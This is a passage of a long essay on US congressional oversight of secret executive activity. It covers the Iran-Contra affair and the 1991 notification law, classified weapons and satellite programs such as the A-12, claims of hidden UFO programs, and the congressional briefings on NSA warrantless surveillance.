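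In August 1985 the press reported that North was raising money for the contras and giving them military advice. On September 5 McFarlane wrote to the House committee of his "deep personal conviction" that no one on his staff had broken the letter or spirit of the law. Lee Hamilton, who had succeeded Boland as the committee's chairman, then called him in. In the committee's soundproof room, McFarlane told members that North had given no military advice and had nothing to do with funds. Hamilton recalled that the members were skeptical and asked the same question in several ways. Hamilton then said he was willing to take McFarlane at his word, and the committee dropped its inquiry. Joel Brinkley, a New York Times reporter who edited the report's abridged edition, tells the story in its introduction.

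Representative Michael Barnes, a leading opponent of aid to the contras, received similar denials that month. Carl Channell, a fundraiser who worked with North, later ran television advertisements attacking Barnes and boasted to North that he had helped ensure Barnes's defeat.

Poindexter replaced McFarlane in December 1985 and repeated the assurances to congressional committees in 1986. Then, with Poindexter's approval, North himself told the House committee that he was not raising funds for the contras or giving them military advice. The committee accepted this too. North later conceded that he had helped make statements to Congress that were "false", "misleading" and "evasive and wrong".

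Hamilton came to think he had been wrong to believe McFarlane, though he saw little choice at the time. "What can you do when they are so willing to lie?" he asked, in Brinkley's paraphrase. The intelligence committee had asked the right questions in 1985, but it relied on the people it questioned to answer honestly. Hamilton could have called for documents and put witnesses under oath. In 1987 he led the House half of a joint investigation that did both, with almost 100 staff on the two panels, and it still took nearly 11 months to answer the questions he had asked McFarlane.

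### Missiles for Iran

The other half of the affair began in the summer of 1985, when Israel proposed selling American-made missiles to Iran in return for seven American hostages held in Lebanon. Shultz and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger objected repeatedly. The United States had an arms embargo against Iran and urged its allies not to sell weapons there. Reagan let the sales proceed, and in August and September Israel sent 504 antitank missiles. The Iranians had promised the release of most of the hostages, but only one, Benjamin Weir, went free.

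In November a plane belonging to a CIA front company carried 18 Hawk antiaircraft missiles from Israel to Iran, which involved the CIA in a covert action without a written finding. On December 5 Reagan signed one intended to authorize the shipment retroactively. It described a straight trade of arms for hostages and did not mention better relations with Iran, which the administration later presented as the purpose. Poindexter destroyed it a year later because, he testified, it would have embarrassed the president politically. The rules on findings were looser then. Reagan's own orders required written approval, but White House lawyers observed in a file now at the Reagan Library that no statute did.

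Reagan signed a new finding on January 6, 1986, and replaced it on January 17 after the CIA's general counsel warned that using Israel as the seller might break the law on arms exports. Under the January 17 finding, the United States would sell the missiles to Iran directly, with the Enterprise as go-between. Reagan directed Casey in the finding not to report it to Congress until told otherwise.

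Reagan could have used the Gang of Eight exception, which dated from an earlier attempt to free hostages, to notify only eight members of Congress. On Poindexter's recommendation, he told none of them, though Bayh had hoped less than six years earlier that somebody in Congress would always know about covert action.

In February the Enterprise sold Iran 1,000 antitank missiles and kept a profit of more than $6 million. North directed part of it to the contras. Poindexter testified that he had approved this "diversion" and had kept it from the president. The sales continued until the autumn, and two more hostages came home.

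### How the affair came out

On October 5, 1986, Nicaraguan soldiers shot down one of Secord's supply planes and captured a crew member, Eugene Hasenfus. Reagan told the public that the US government had no connection with the flight, and Elliott Abrams, the assistant secretary of state for the region, told Congress the same. On November 3 a Lebanese magazine, *Al-Shiraa*, reported that McFarlane had secretly visited Tehran. He had gone there in May with missile parts.

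Administration witnesses then told Congress that the government had not known of the 1985 Israeli shipments when they took place, while North and Poindexter shredded documents. On November 22 a Justice Department official searching North's files found a memo about the diversion, and Attorney General Edwin Meese announced it three days later. Congress had not uncovered either operation on its own, although North's contra network had run for about two years and the first missiles had gone to Iran more than 14 months earlier.

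### What the joint committees concluded

Each house set up a select committee in January 1987. The committees held three months of televised hearings and published a joint report on November 18. U.S. Congress' *Excerpts of the Report of Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair* (1987) contains the majority's main conclusions. The majority found "pervasive dishonesty and inordinate secrecy". They argued that officials had evaded the Constitution's most important check, Congress's control over what a president can spend, by paying for a war with money from abroad. They could not establish whether Reagan had known of the diversion, because North and Poindexter had destroyed records and Casey had died. They still held the president ultimately responsible because he had let his aides believe they were carrying out his wishes.

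North and Poindexter had blamed the secrecy on the danger of leaks from Congress. The majority answered that the intelligence committees routinely received the most highly classified information. It also pointed out that foreign governments had helped pay for North's contra operation and that, by his own testimony, the press in the Soviet Union, Cuba and Nicaragua knew about it. Poindexter had kept parts of both operations even from Shultz, who posed little security risk. I doubt that briefing eight legislators would have done any further harm.

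The majority also believed that if the president had reported the Iran sales, the intelligence committees would probably have joined Shultz and Weinberger in objecting. That seems likely, but their objections might not have changed anything, since Reagan had already overruled his secretaries of state and defense.

Eight Republicans dissented, among them Representative Dick Cheney, the future vice president. They wrote that the majority had reached "hysterical conclusions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Final Iran-Contra Report Says Reagan Failed Duty*. They granted that the administration had made mistakes of judgment, but they cited the framers' intentions, early presidents' practice and court rulings to argue that the Constitution gives the president the leading role in foreign affairs. In their view, Congress could refuse to pay for a policy but could not use its power over money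 to stop the president and his staff from dealing with foreign governments. They thought Reagan had been within his rights to delay notifying Congress of the Iran sales. They also urged Congress to stop its own leaks, partly by merging the two intelligence committees into one.

The two sides disagreed about how far Congress's power over money reaches. If a president may ask allies to fund what Congress has refused to fund, the refusal has little force. The dissenters were more persuasive in arguing that the Boland Amendments had changed from year to year and used vague terms. This left room for honest disagreement about who was covered, but it does not explain the false answers to Hamilton.

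The majority's proposals were far more modest than the reforms after Watergate. The committees thought the law was sound but individuals had failed to obey it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Puts Ultimate Iran Blame on Reagan*. The criminal cases had little lasting effect. Juries convicted North and Poindexter, but an appeals court overturned the verdicts because their immunized testimony to Congress might have influenced the trials. McFarlane and Abrams pleaded guilty to withholding information from Congress, and President George H. W. Bush pardoned both in 1992.

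### The fight over "timely" notice

The rule that late notice must still come "in a timely fashion" was one part of the law that did look deficient. Reagan had not notified the committees before they learned of the operation from a magazine. Meese asked the Justice Department's lawyers whether the delay was legal. *The President's Compliance with the "Timely Notification" Requirement of Section 501(b)* (1986), their opinion of December 17, concluded that it was.

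The lawyers argued that the Constitution, by giving the president "the executive Power", gives him nearly all authority over relations with other countries, and that secret diplomacy and intelligence operations are at the core of that authority. They relied heavily on *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), in which the Supreme Court called the president the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations. A law that limited this authority would raise constitutional doubts, so they read any ambiguity in the 1980 act in the president's favor. They considered "timely" ambiguous because Congress had required the committees to be kept "fully and currently informed" in ordinary cases and had chosen a looser word for this one. They concluded that the president could wait until he judged that telling Congress would not endanger the operation's success. He could also treat several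 related operations as one and wait until the last had ended.

The argument had weak points, some of which the lawyers acknowledged. In *Curtiss-Wright* the president had acted with congressional authorization, so the court did not have to decide what he could do against Congress's wishes. Senator Huddleston, who had managed the 1980 bill, had wanted notice "as soon as possible", though he knew that the executive branch disagreed. Stansfield Turner, Carter's CIA director, had testified that Congress should generally hear about long-running activities at the start. The lawyers replied that "generally" allowed exceptions. They said in a footnote that they had written under "urgent time pressures" and had not tried to analyze the arguments on both sides.

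Their test also set no time limit, so an operation that kept failing could always seem to need more secrecy. The Iranians repeatedly broke their promises, and each time the hope of freeing the remaining hostages was a reason to delay telling Congress.

The joint committees had recommended that the president be required to notify Congress within 48 hours of approving a finding, even in the rarest cases. Senator William Cohen, a Republican who had signed the majority report, sponsored a bill that would require this, and the Senate passed it 71 to 19 in March 1988. The Reagan administration opposed the bill as unconstitutional, and it never reached a vote in the full House.

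After Bush took office in 1989, the Senate committee's leaders settled for a promise from him. In letters of October 30 to Cohen and David Boren, the committee's chairman, Bush wrote that he expected to give notice in advance almost always, and within a few days otherwise. He added that if he withheld notice for longer, he would be relying on his constitutional powers. The White House considered the matter closed. In a reply prepared for Senator Frank Murkowski and now held at the National Security Archive, officials expressed disappointment at having to deal with timely notice "yet another time".

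In 1990 House and Senate negotiators reopened the question of how soon presidents must notify Congress of covert action. In the explanatory statement accompanying the intelligence bill for 1991, they wrote that "in a timely fashion" should now mean "within a few days", with no exceptions. Bush had also used the phrase "within a few days", but he had left room for exceptions. The bill also defined covert action to include any American "request" that a foreign government or private citizen carry one out, which would have covered much of what McFarlane and North had done.

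Bush refused to sign the bill, and it died on November 30. In *Memorandum of Disapproval for the Intelligence Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1991*, Bush (1990) objected mainly to the word "request". He argued that diplomats could not be sure which conversations they would have to report, and that foreign governments might avoid some subjects. He also called the reading of "timely" an unconstitutional limit on the president.

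### What the 1991 Act changed

Congress rewrote the bill to meet both objections. The White House had worried that officials would need a finding merely to sound out a foreign government, and the Senate Intelligence Committee agreed to new wording. The House approved the final version by 419 votes to 4 on July 31, 1991 (Voteview, *102nd Congress > House > Vote 228*, 1991), and Bush signed it two weeks later. William Conner, in *Intelligence Oversight*, calls it the first significant law in more than a decade to repair intelligence oversight. It repealed what remained of Hughes-Ryan and defined covert action in statute for the first time. Most of its new rules addressed things officials had done in 1985 and 1986.

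| What officials did | What the 1991 Act required |
|---|---|
| Sent missiles to Iran on the president's spoken approval | A written finding, within 48 hours of the decision in an emergency |
| Had the president sign a finding after the November 1985 shipment | No finding may authorize what has already happened |
| Ran the contra war from the National Security Council staff, which they considered exempt | The rules cover every part of the government, and a finding must name each agency with a significant role |
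| Worked through Israel, Secord and other outsiders | A finding must state whether an outside party will take part |
| Paid with foreign gifts and missile profits | No agency may spend any funds available to it on a covert action without a finding, even if Congress did not appropriate them |

The rule on outsiders was weaker than it looks, because Congress would learn that a third party was involved but not which one, as the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. A committee could read that a foreign government would help without knowing whether it was Britain or Saudi Arabia. The definition of covert action also no longer included the word "request," so an official who encouraged an ally to act on its own could argue that no American covert action had taken place.

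The act kept the phrase "in a timely fashion" without setting a number of days. It created no penalty for failing to notify Congress, and a president could still tell nobody in advance. In his *Statement on Signing the Intelligence Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1991* (Bush, 1991), the president welcomed that the requirement had not changed in substance and promised to follow his 1989 letters. He added that nothing in the act could reduce his constitutional authority to withhold information whose disclosure might significantly harm foreign relations or national security.

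## Special access programs: the A-12 aircraft, a stealth satellite and claims of hidden programs

Just over two weeks after the Iran-Contra committees published their report, Congress also set rules for secret weapons programs. Its *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (1987) created Section 119 of Title 10, which governs how special access programs are reported to the defense committees.

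The House Armed Services Committee calculated that spending on "black" programs, a loose term for the most secret ones, had grown eightfold between 1981 and 1986. Its chairman, Les Aspin, said that much of the money had gone to two weapons, the B-2 stealth bomber and the Advanced Cruise Missile. *Special Access Programs and the Defense Budget* (Maroni, 1989) reported that there was no authoritative public total. Press accounts put spending at $5.5 billion in fiscal year 1981 and at between $24 billion and $35 billion in the request for 1990, but these figures included some intelligence programs.

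Most members of Congress could not examine this spending. A member from outside the defense committees had to ask the chairman of one of those committees for access. The chairman and the senior minority member then advised the Pentagon, which made the decision. Some members suspected that the armed services were using secrecy to get around purchasing rules or to hide bad management. A Pentagon commission had considered that possibility in 1985 and found no real evidence of it.

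In 1987 the Defense Investigative Service, which inspected contractors' security, reported on 101 special access programs at 607 contractor sites. According to the House committee, the report found a "significant number" of programs that were illegitimate or unknown to the people meant to police them. Inspectors had never visited a quarter of the contractors' operations. A Pentagon official called the finding about illegitimate programs "completely wrong", but the secretary of defense approved 40 of the 42 changes that a review panel then proposed.

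Section 119 combined two amendments. Representative Barbara Boxer's amendment led to the yearly notice of new programs, which at first had to cover existing programs too. Senator Lowell Weicker's amendment led to the yearly budget report. According to notes in the U.S. Code, the first budget report also had to show how much money the Pentagon had requested and received for these programs in each of the previous five years.

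The Pentagon said that it needed no new law and that wider access would "tempt fate". Aspin, one of the cleared overseers, also thought the existing system had "worked reasonably well", and some committee staff argued that they studied secret programs more closely than ordinary ones. Maroni pointed out that nobody outside the process could check this.

Congress also used the 1987 act to demand standard cost reports on three secret weapons. One was the Navy's new attack plane, the A-12.

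### The A-12

The Navy began the A-12 as a special access program in 1984 to replace its aging A-6 bombers. The plane was meant to be hard to detect by radar and able to fly from aircraft carriers. In January 1988 the Navy hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop it, with a first flight due in June 1990. The contract had a ceiling of $4.78 billion, and the companies had to absorb any costs above that. The Navy planned to buy 858 planes.

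A Pentagon office routinely checked large contracts for signs of cost overruns. Abba (2026), who was one of its senior analysts, writes in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* that the office could not do this for the A-12 because the program was so highly classified.

Others with access did see trouble. In July 1989 a Navy cost analyst calculated that the contract might run $200 million over its ceiling. The program manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, used lower estimates in his reports to superiors that November and in February 1990. The Pentagon comptroller's staff warned that the program was two years late and $500 million over the ceiling. The staff shelved the warning because "no one agreed with us", one of them said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991).

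In December 1989 Dick Cheney, by then the secretary of defense, ordered a review of four major aircraft programs, including the A-12. The review finally allowed the cost office to examine the A-12 program. One of its analysts received access on March 26, 1990, and reported the same day that the contract was a disaster. Gary Christle, who ran the office, checked the data and concluded that the overrun would be at least $1 billion.

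John Betti, the under secretary in charge of buying weapons, heard this on April 4 and telephoned the heads of the two companies on April 13. General Dynamics admitted to a possible overrun of $100 million to $300 million, which it said the companies could absorb, and McDonnell Douglas expected none. Betti accepted the assurances. He considered Christle very knowledgeable but "a new kid on the block" on the A-12. Cheney attended two briefings at which someone mentioned the $1 billion estimate, but no one pressed it.

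On April 26 Cheney told Congress that the A-12 would fly by early 1991 and that the companies would finish development within the ceiling. He also cut the planned purchase to 620 planes.

Eight days later the companies told Elberfeld that they would very likely exceed the ceiling. Elberfeld wanted to brief the Navy's head of acquisition, Gerald Cann, but his superior, Rear Admiral John Calvert, did not want to bring Cann a problem without a solution. Elberfeld cut his briefing to two pages and then to one, and at the meeting with Cann he said nothing about the problem. On May 31 the Navy ordered the first six production planes for about $1.2 billion. The next day the companies formally announced that the first flight would be late, that the overrun was more than they could absorb and that the plane would not meet some of its specifications.

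The cost reports that Congress had demanded in 1987 did not help much. *Navy A-12* (1990), by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), describes how those reports reached the committees. One arrived the day before Cheney testified and still showed plans for 858 planes and a first flight in June. The next, dated June 1990, reached Congress on October 29, after both houses had passed the defense spending bill and gone home. GAO had been studying the plane's costs and the Navy's need for it since August 1989. It published its own report on December 31, 1990, a week before the program was canceled.

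Chester Paul Beach, a Navy lawyer, led the internal inquiry, which took sworn testimony. He reported in November 1990 that the companies' cost-tracking systems worked well and that analysts had interpreted the data correctly, but managers had not acted on the findings. According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), he blamed an "abiding cultural problem" and expected similar failures unless the Navy solved it. The Navy secretary removed two admirals and Elberfeld from their posts, and Betti resigned.

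By then the Navy program office expected development to cost $8.4 billion, including the government's own expenses, and a separate Pentagon cost group expected $10.6 billion, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991). Cheney complained that nobody could tell him how much more the plane would cost, and on January 7, 1991, the Navy canceled the contract. It had paid the companies about $2.7 billion and received no planes.

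The government demanded $1.35 billion back, and the companies sued. They argued that the Navy had withheld what it knew about building stealth aircraft. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that courts could not try that defense without exposing state secrets, and it left each side with the money it already had. The parties settled in 2014.

Secrecy clearly contributed to the A-12's failure, and Air & Space Forces Magazine listed it among four causes. The program had abandoned standard reporting procedures, people passed on information by word of mouth, and aides to Cheney and the Navy secretary could not get access. The cost office went without access for two years. It would probably have caught the overrun in that time, judging by how quickly it did so once it had access. The Department of Defense Inspector General urged Cheney to address the oversight of special access programs.

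But secrecy does not explain what happened once the cost office had access. Betti and Cheney both heard the $1 billion figure before Cheney testified on April 26, and they chose to believe the people running the program instead. Congress then relied on Cheney, although its cleared staff could have asked for the companies' monthly cost data and would have learned more from it than from his testimony.

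### The stealth satellite

The Senate Intelligence Committee knew a great deal about a secret satellite program and tried to cancel it. The public knows the program as the successor to Misty, a satellite built to be hard to detect in orbit because other countries hide things when they know an American satellite is overhead. According to the historian Jeffrey Richelson, the first Misty went up in 1990 and the second in 1999. The government has not confirmed any of this, so the identification comes from Richelson, press reports and outside analysts.

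On December 8, 2004, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, told the Senate that he would vote against that year's intelligence bill because of one program, which he called "totally unjustified and very wasteful and dangerous to national security". He could not name it or say what it did. He said the Senate had voted to end the program in each of the previous two years but had lost each time in negotiations over the spending bill.

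Senator Ron Wyden gave more of the reasoning in the Congressional Record's *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* (2004). He said the committee had raised concerns for four years and its votes to cancel the program had been unanimous. Independent reviews had found that the program filled no major gap in intelligence. Adversaries had changed their habits, which weakened the original case for it, and other programs could do the same job for less money and with less technical risk. Wyden invited other senators to a committee briefing, and Rockefeller said he would probably ask for a closed session of the full Senate if the program came back the next year. They and two other Democrats, Carl Levin and Richard Durbin, refused to sign the final version of the bill.

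Reporters soon worked out which program the senators probably meant. The *Washington Post* described a stealth satellite whose projected cost had risen from $5 billion to nearly $9.5 billion. A government agency asked the Justice Department to investigate the leak. Rockefeller's office said security officials had approved his remarks in advance, but Republican leaders still considered disciplining the senators, according to *Fight Over Secret Satellite Program Is Revived* (Starks, 2007).

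The program survived because other cleared overseers wanted it. The appropriations committees of both houses supported it, and so did the House intelligence committee, as the National Security Archive noted at the time. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld was another backer. The Senate committee's position was to authorize no money, but the appropriators provided it anyway. (The split between committees that authorize programs and committees that fund them comes up again with the 9/11 Commission.)

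The satellite's opponents had few ways to find allies. In an open dispute over a weapon, they could have published the independent reviews and called outside experts to testify. Steven Aftergood, who published the newsletter *Secrecy News*, pointed out to Starks that the companies building a secret program have clearance to discuss it with Congress, while its outside critics do not. Wyden's invitation was a poor substitute because he was asking busy senators to take an interest in something he could not describe.

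In May 2007 the House passed an intelligence bill that ended a satellite program it had previously supported. On June 19 Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, told a conference on workplace diversity that when he took the job he had been advised to "kill a multibillion-dollar program" and that he had just done so. He would not name it. The Associated Press, in a report carried by Fox News, confirmed that it was the Misty successor. John Murtha, who chaired the House defense appropriations subcommittee, was furious that McConnell had joked about the program in public after briefing him on it in a secure room.

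Representative Heather Wilson, a Republican on the House committee, said that most of the people involved had reached the same conclusion at about the same time, based on cost, schedule and performance. The Senate committee had reached it years earlier. Its objections may have helped persuade the others, but the decision became public only when the executive branch changed its mind. It is hard for outsiders to judge whether the decision was right. Peter Hoekstra, the House committee's senior Republican, said the program had been "there for a reason" and asked what would replace it, and China had tested an antisatellite weapon that January.

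### Claims of programs hidden from Congress

Senators knew about the stealth satellite, but in July 2023 a House subcommittee heard sworn testimony that officials had concealed whole programs from Congress. David Grusch, a former Air Force intelligence officer, had worked with a Pentagon task force on unidentified anomalous phenomena, the government's term for UFOs. He testified that the government had for decades run a program to recover crashed craft of nonhuman origin and copy their technology. He said its managers funded it by diverting money from other programs. He had not seen any such craft himself, and he said officials had refused him access to the program. He based his claims on interviews with more than 40 people over four years, and offered to give names and places only in a closed session.

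Overseers cannot easily check claims of hidden programs, because a program missing from the Pentagon's yearly report may be hidden or may not exist. Unregistered secret programs have existed, if the House committee's account of the 1987 inspection is right. Maroni found that no single committee aide had access to every special access program. The Pentagon assured her that Congress collectively knew of them all, but no one in Congress could confirm it.

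In December 2022, before Grusch testified, Congress told the Pentagon's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office to review the government's record on the subject since 1945, and it allowed people bound by secrecy agreements to talk to the office. According to the first volume of the office's historical report, published in March 2024, its staff studied earlier official investigations, searched classified and open archives, and interviewed about 30 people. When an interviewee named a secret program, the staff took the name to the officials who oversee such programs. They also questioned executives of the companies supposedly involved, who denied involvement.

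The office found no evidence that the government or any company had recovered or copied extraterrestrial technology. It concluded that some interviewees had mistaken real secret programs for work on such technology, and that a small group of believers had largely been repeating one another's stories. One program that interviewees named, Kona Blue, was a proposal that the Department of Homeland Security had rejected.

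This is fairly strong evidence against the specific claims the office checked. It is weaker evidence that nothing is hidden, because the office belongs to the Pentagon and depended on officials and companies to answer truthfully, much as Lee Hamilton had depended on Robert McFarlane in 1985. In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Air Force officers had for decades given some new commanders of secret programs a fake briefing about alien technology, apparently as a hazing ritual. The office had learned of this before it published its review but left it out. The fake briefings make it easier to explain what Grusch's sources said without alien technology, but skeptics of the review can fairly complain about the omission.

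In 2023 the Senate adopted a plan by Senators Chuck Schumer and Mike Rounds for an independent board with power to obtain and release records. Negotiators with the House dropped the board and kept only a requirement to collect records at the National Archives. In the same act, Congress barred spending intelligence money on restricted programs about unidentified craft unless the director of national intelligence had told Congress about them. This rule gives an insider a clear violation to report, but it does little if no insider reports it. In December 2025 Congress also required briefings on military intercepts of unidentified objects over North America, going back to 2004.

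In February 2026 President Trump said he would direct the Pentagon and other agencies to identify and release their files on the subject. Because the agencies would identify the files themselves, the public would still depend on the institutions that Grusch had accused of hiding the programs.

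## NSA surveillance after September 11

On October 4, 2001, a little over three weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to intercept certain communications without court approval. At first, his officials told only four members of Congress about the program, which had the code name Stellar Wind.

After the Church Committee's investigation, Congress had passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) to prevent this kind of surveillance. The act set up a secret court. Officials who want to wiretap someone in the United States for intelligence purposes generally have to show the court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. Bush's order let the NSA bypass the court and intercept a call or an email if one party was abroad and there was "a reasonable basis to conclude" that one party belonged to al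 Qaeda or was working with it. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales described the interceptions this way in 2005 (quoted in Cumming, 2006, *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed*, a Congressional Research Service memo). The NSA also collected records of phone calls and emails in bulk, which showed who had contacted whom and when, but not what they had said. Bush renewed the order about every 45 days.

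John Yoo, a Justice Department lawyer, wrote the first legal opinions supporting the program. He argued that the Constitution gave the president the power to conduct this surveillance in wartime, whatever FISA required. Nobody else in his office knew about the program until he left in May 2003, so no colleague there could check his reasoning. The department later added that Congress had approved the surveillance when it authorized force against those responsible for the attacks. *Presidential Authority to Conduct Warrantless Electronic Surveillance to Gather Foreign Intelligence Information*, by Bazan and Elsea, two lawyers at the Congressional Research Service, examined both claims. According to the *Washington Post*'s summary, they concluded that the program conflicted with existing law and rested on weak arguments.

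### Who heard about it

The White House first briefed the leaders of the two intelligence committees, the Gang of Four, about the NSA's surveillance program on October 25, 2001. It held 17 briefings before the program became public in December 2005, according to the inspectors general who later investigated it. Members could not bring staff or take notes, and they said the administration had forbidden them to tell anyone else in Congress, including other members of their own committees.

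Those briefed later disagreed about what they had heard. Senator Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate committee in 2001, said he had left the first briefing thinking that the NSA was adopting new technology for intercepting foreign calls. He did not recall anyone telling him that the agency would eavesdrop on people in the United States without warrants. Without notes, he could not prove his account.

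Nancy Pelosi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee, had asked about the NSA's authority even earlier. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, had told her committee about changes he had made since the attacks. In an October 11 letter to him, which Daily Kos quoted after it was declassified, she asked "whether, and to what extent" the NSA had specific authorization from the president. Hayden replied that he had been describing steps he took on his own authority. Bush had signed the Stellar Wind order a week before she wrote.

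### The Rockefeller letter

Jay Rockefeller became the Senate committee's vice chairman in January 2003 but was not briefed on the program until July 17. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney the same day. According to the Lear Center's *Read Rockefeller's Letter*, he wrote by hand because he could not tell even a typist about the program.

In a letter to Cheney, whose main passages Media Matters (2006) published, Rockefeller said the activities raised "profound oversight issues". He was "neither a technician, nor an attorney", and because he could not consult staff or counsel, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the activities. The briefing had reminded him of a Pentagon plan, run by the Iran-Contra figure John Poindexter, to search huge collections of personal data for signs of terrorism. Rockefeller kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure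 offices. The journalist James Risen found no evidence that Cheney ever answered, according to a passage from his book reproduced by EFF, a digital rights group.

Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005, after the program had become public. Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, told The Washington Times (2005) that he had "no recollection" of Rockefeller objecting at the many briefings they attended together. Roberts remembered Rockefeller often telling Cheney that he supported the program, most recently two weeks earlier. Rockefeller responded that the real question was whether the administration had informed Congress as the law required.

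Both men may have been telling the truth, since Rockefeller could have had doubts in 2003 and accepted the program later. Roberts also reasonably said that Rockefeller could have raised his concerns with the other members who knew about the program. But those members had no lawyer with them at the briefings either, so talking to Roberts would not have given Rockefeller the means he had asked for to judge the program.

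### The meeting of March 2004

The first serious challenge to the program came from the Justice Department. Jack Goldsmith, who took over the office where Yoo had worked, concluded that part of the program had no sound legal basis. James Comey, acting as attorney general while John Ashcroft was in the hospital, refused to approve another renewal of the order, which was due to expire on March 11, 2004.

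On the afternoon of March 10, 2004, Cheney and Gonzales, then the White House counsel, called in the congressional leaders and the heads of the intelligence committees. Gonzales testified in 2007 that he had told them about Comey's objection and asked whether Congress could pass emergency legislation. He said the group agreed that the program should continue for the time being and that a bill would probably expose it. Pelosi said she had made her disagreement clear. Tom Daschle, then the Senate Democratic leader, did not remember the meeting and was certain he had not encouraged the administration to go ahead. Rockefeller accused Gonzales of making up his account. Notes that Gonzales wrote a few days after the meeting, at Bush's request, supported his version, but the members had no record of their own.

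That evening Gonzales went to Ashcroft's hospital room to ask him to approve the program, and Ashcroft refused. Bush renewed it the next day without the Justice Department's approval. Comey, FBI director Robert Mueller and several others prepared to resign, and within days Bush agreed to changes and stopped the bulk collection of email records. The court authorized a version of that collection in July.

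Even if Gonzales's account is accurate, the eight leaders heard about a difficult legal dispute one day before the deadline, from the side that wanted to continue the program. The officials who forced Bush to change the program had studied it for months and could threaten to resign.

### Exposure and the inspectors general

On December 16, 2005, Risen and Eric Lichtblau revealed the interception program in the *New York Times*, which had held the story for about a year at the administration's request. Bush confirmed it the next day. He said officials had briefed congressional leaders more than a dozen times, and later said those leaders had been able to express approval or disapproval. According to Cumming, two of the members who had raised concerns said they had not had that opportunity.

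The administration then briefed more members of Congress, and by May 2006 it had briefed every member of both intelligence committees. In January 2007 it put the interceptions under the FISA court's authority. In 2008 Congress passed a law to cover surveillance of foreigners abroad, which also required the inspectors general of five agencies to review the earlier program.

The inspectors general interviewed more than 200 people, but Ashcroft, Yoo, former CIA director George Tenet and Cheney's aide David Addington refused to talk to them, according to Democracy Now!'s *Gov't Report* (2009). They released their unclassified report on July 10, 2009. According to a *New York Times* account republished by Nancy Pelosi's office as *IGs' Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009), they found that the program had received too little legal review at the start and that its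 value was unclear. Hayden told them that no member of Congress had suggested that the NSA stop the program.

The committees also received a much longer classified version. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General acknowledged that part of it became public in 2015 because the *New York Times* had sued for its release.

### Whether limited notice was lawful

Hayden's remark carries less weight if the administration was not entitled to choose which members of Congress to brief. Jane Harman, who had attended the briefings as the House committee's senior Democrat, concluded that it was not. She wrote to Bush on January 4, 2006, that briefing only some members of the committees "violates the specific requirements" of the National Security Act (quoted in beSpacific, *Limited Congressional Briefings on NSA Spying "Inconsistent With the Law"*, 2006).

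Cumming reached nearly the same conclusion two weeks later. The president may limit notice to the Gang of Eight only for a covert action, and the NSA program appeared to be intelligence gathering, which he must report to the committees. Cumming wrote that notifying only the eight therefore "would appear to be inconsistent with the law".

Some Republicans shared this reading. Senator Mike DeWine said at a February 2006 hearing that the eight had no statutory role outside covert action (quoted by the Federation of American Scientists). In 2009 President Obama's nominees for director of national intelligence and CIA director, Dennis Blair and Leon Panetta, also told the Senate that the program had not been covert action. Secrecy News (2009) noted that neither had yet seen the classified details.

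The administration's best defense was the clause requiring "due regard" for sensitive sources and methods. The administration could also point out that committee leaders had long accepted restricted briefings. Cumming acknowledged both arguments but observed that in 1980 Congress had expected agencies to withhold "certain sensitive aspects" of a program and had not said they could hide the program itself from the committees.

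Peter Hoekstra, the House committee's chairman, rejected the memo in a letter of February 1, published by the House Intelligence Committee (2006). He argued that under the law the president and the committees must set up reporting procedures, and that his and Harman's briefings had followed practices developed that way. He also argued that the law requires notice to the committee, not to each member, and that chairmen regularly accept reports on behalf of their committees.

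The argument about chairmen is reasonable for an ordinary report, which a chairman can share with colleagues. But the administration had told the leaders not to share what they heard, so the committees never received it in any useful sense. The argument about procedures is even weaker. Rollins and Lange concluded that Congress apparently meant the committees' full membership, not just the leaders, to settle those procedures.

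The committees' rules gave every member access to all papers and other material their committee received. Hoekstra replied that the rules covered only physical documents. On his reading, the administration could keep a program from most of the committee by describing it aloud instead of in writing. No court ruled on the dispute.

### Telephone records and the account few members read

The government continued the bulk collection of telephone records after 2005, but now it had court orders and wrote an account for Congress. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed in October 2001, allowed the FBI to seek FISA court orders for "any tangible things" relevant to an investigation. In May 2006 the court accepted the government's argument that practically all Americans' call records were relevant because analysts needed the whole collection to find unknown contacts of terrorists.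 Phone companies then sent new records every day to the NSA, which kept them for five years.

An analyst started with a phone number that the NSA had reason to link to terrorism, and could then look at the numbers in contact with it, their contacts, and the contacts of those. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, later calculated that if every number had 75 new contacts, the third step alone would reach more than 420,000 numbers (75 × 75 × 75).

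Section 215 would expire unless Congress voted to renew it. In 2009 and again in February 2011, the Justice Department sent the intelligence committees a short classified description of the program and asked them to make it available to all members. It correctly stated the main point, that the orders covered substantially all calls handled by the companies involved, including calls entirely within the United States. Members had to read the description in a secure room.

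In 2010 the leaders of both intelligence committees told their colleagues that they could read the description of the program. The Senate committee repeated the offer in 2011, but the House committee, by then under Mike Rogers, did not pass it on. More than 90 members had joined the House after the 2010 invitation. The House renewed Section 215 in May 2011 by 250 votes to 153. When the House committee's failure to pass on the offer became public in 2013, the committee said it had held classified briefings open to all members. But a member who had never heard of the program had little reason to attend and little basis for knowing what to ask.

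### Warnings without an explanation

Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, Democrats on the intelligence committee, knew about the program and opposed it. During the 2011 debate Wyden warned that when Americans found out how the government had secretly interpreted the law, "they will be stunned and they will be angry", and Udall gave a similar warning. They could not explain the interpretation, so colleagues who had not gone to the secure room had to decide whether to trust them or the committee's leaders. The Senate renewed the law by 72 votes to 23.

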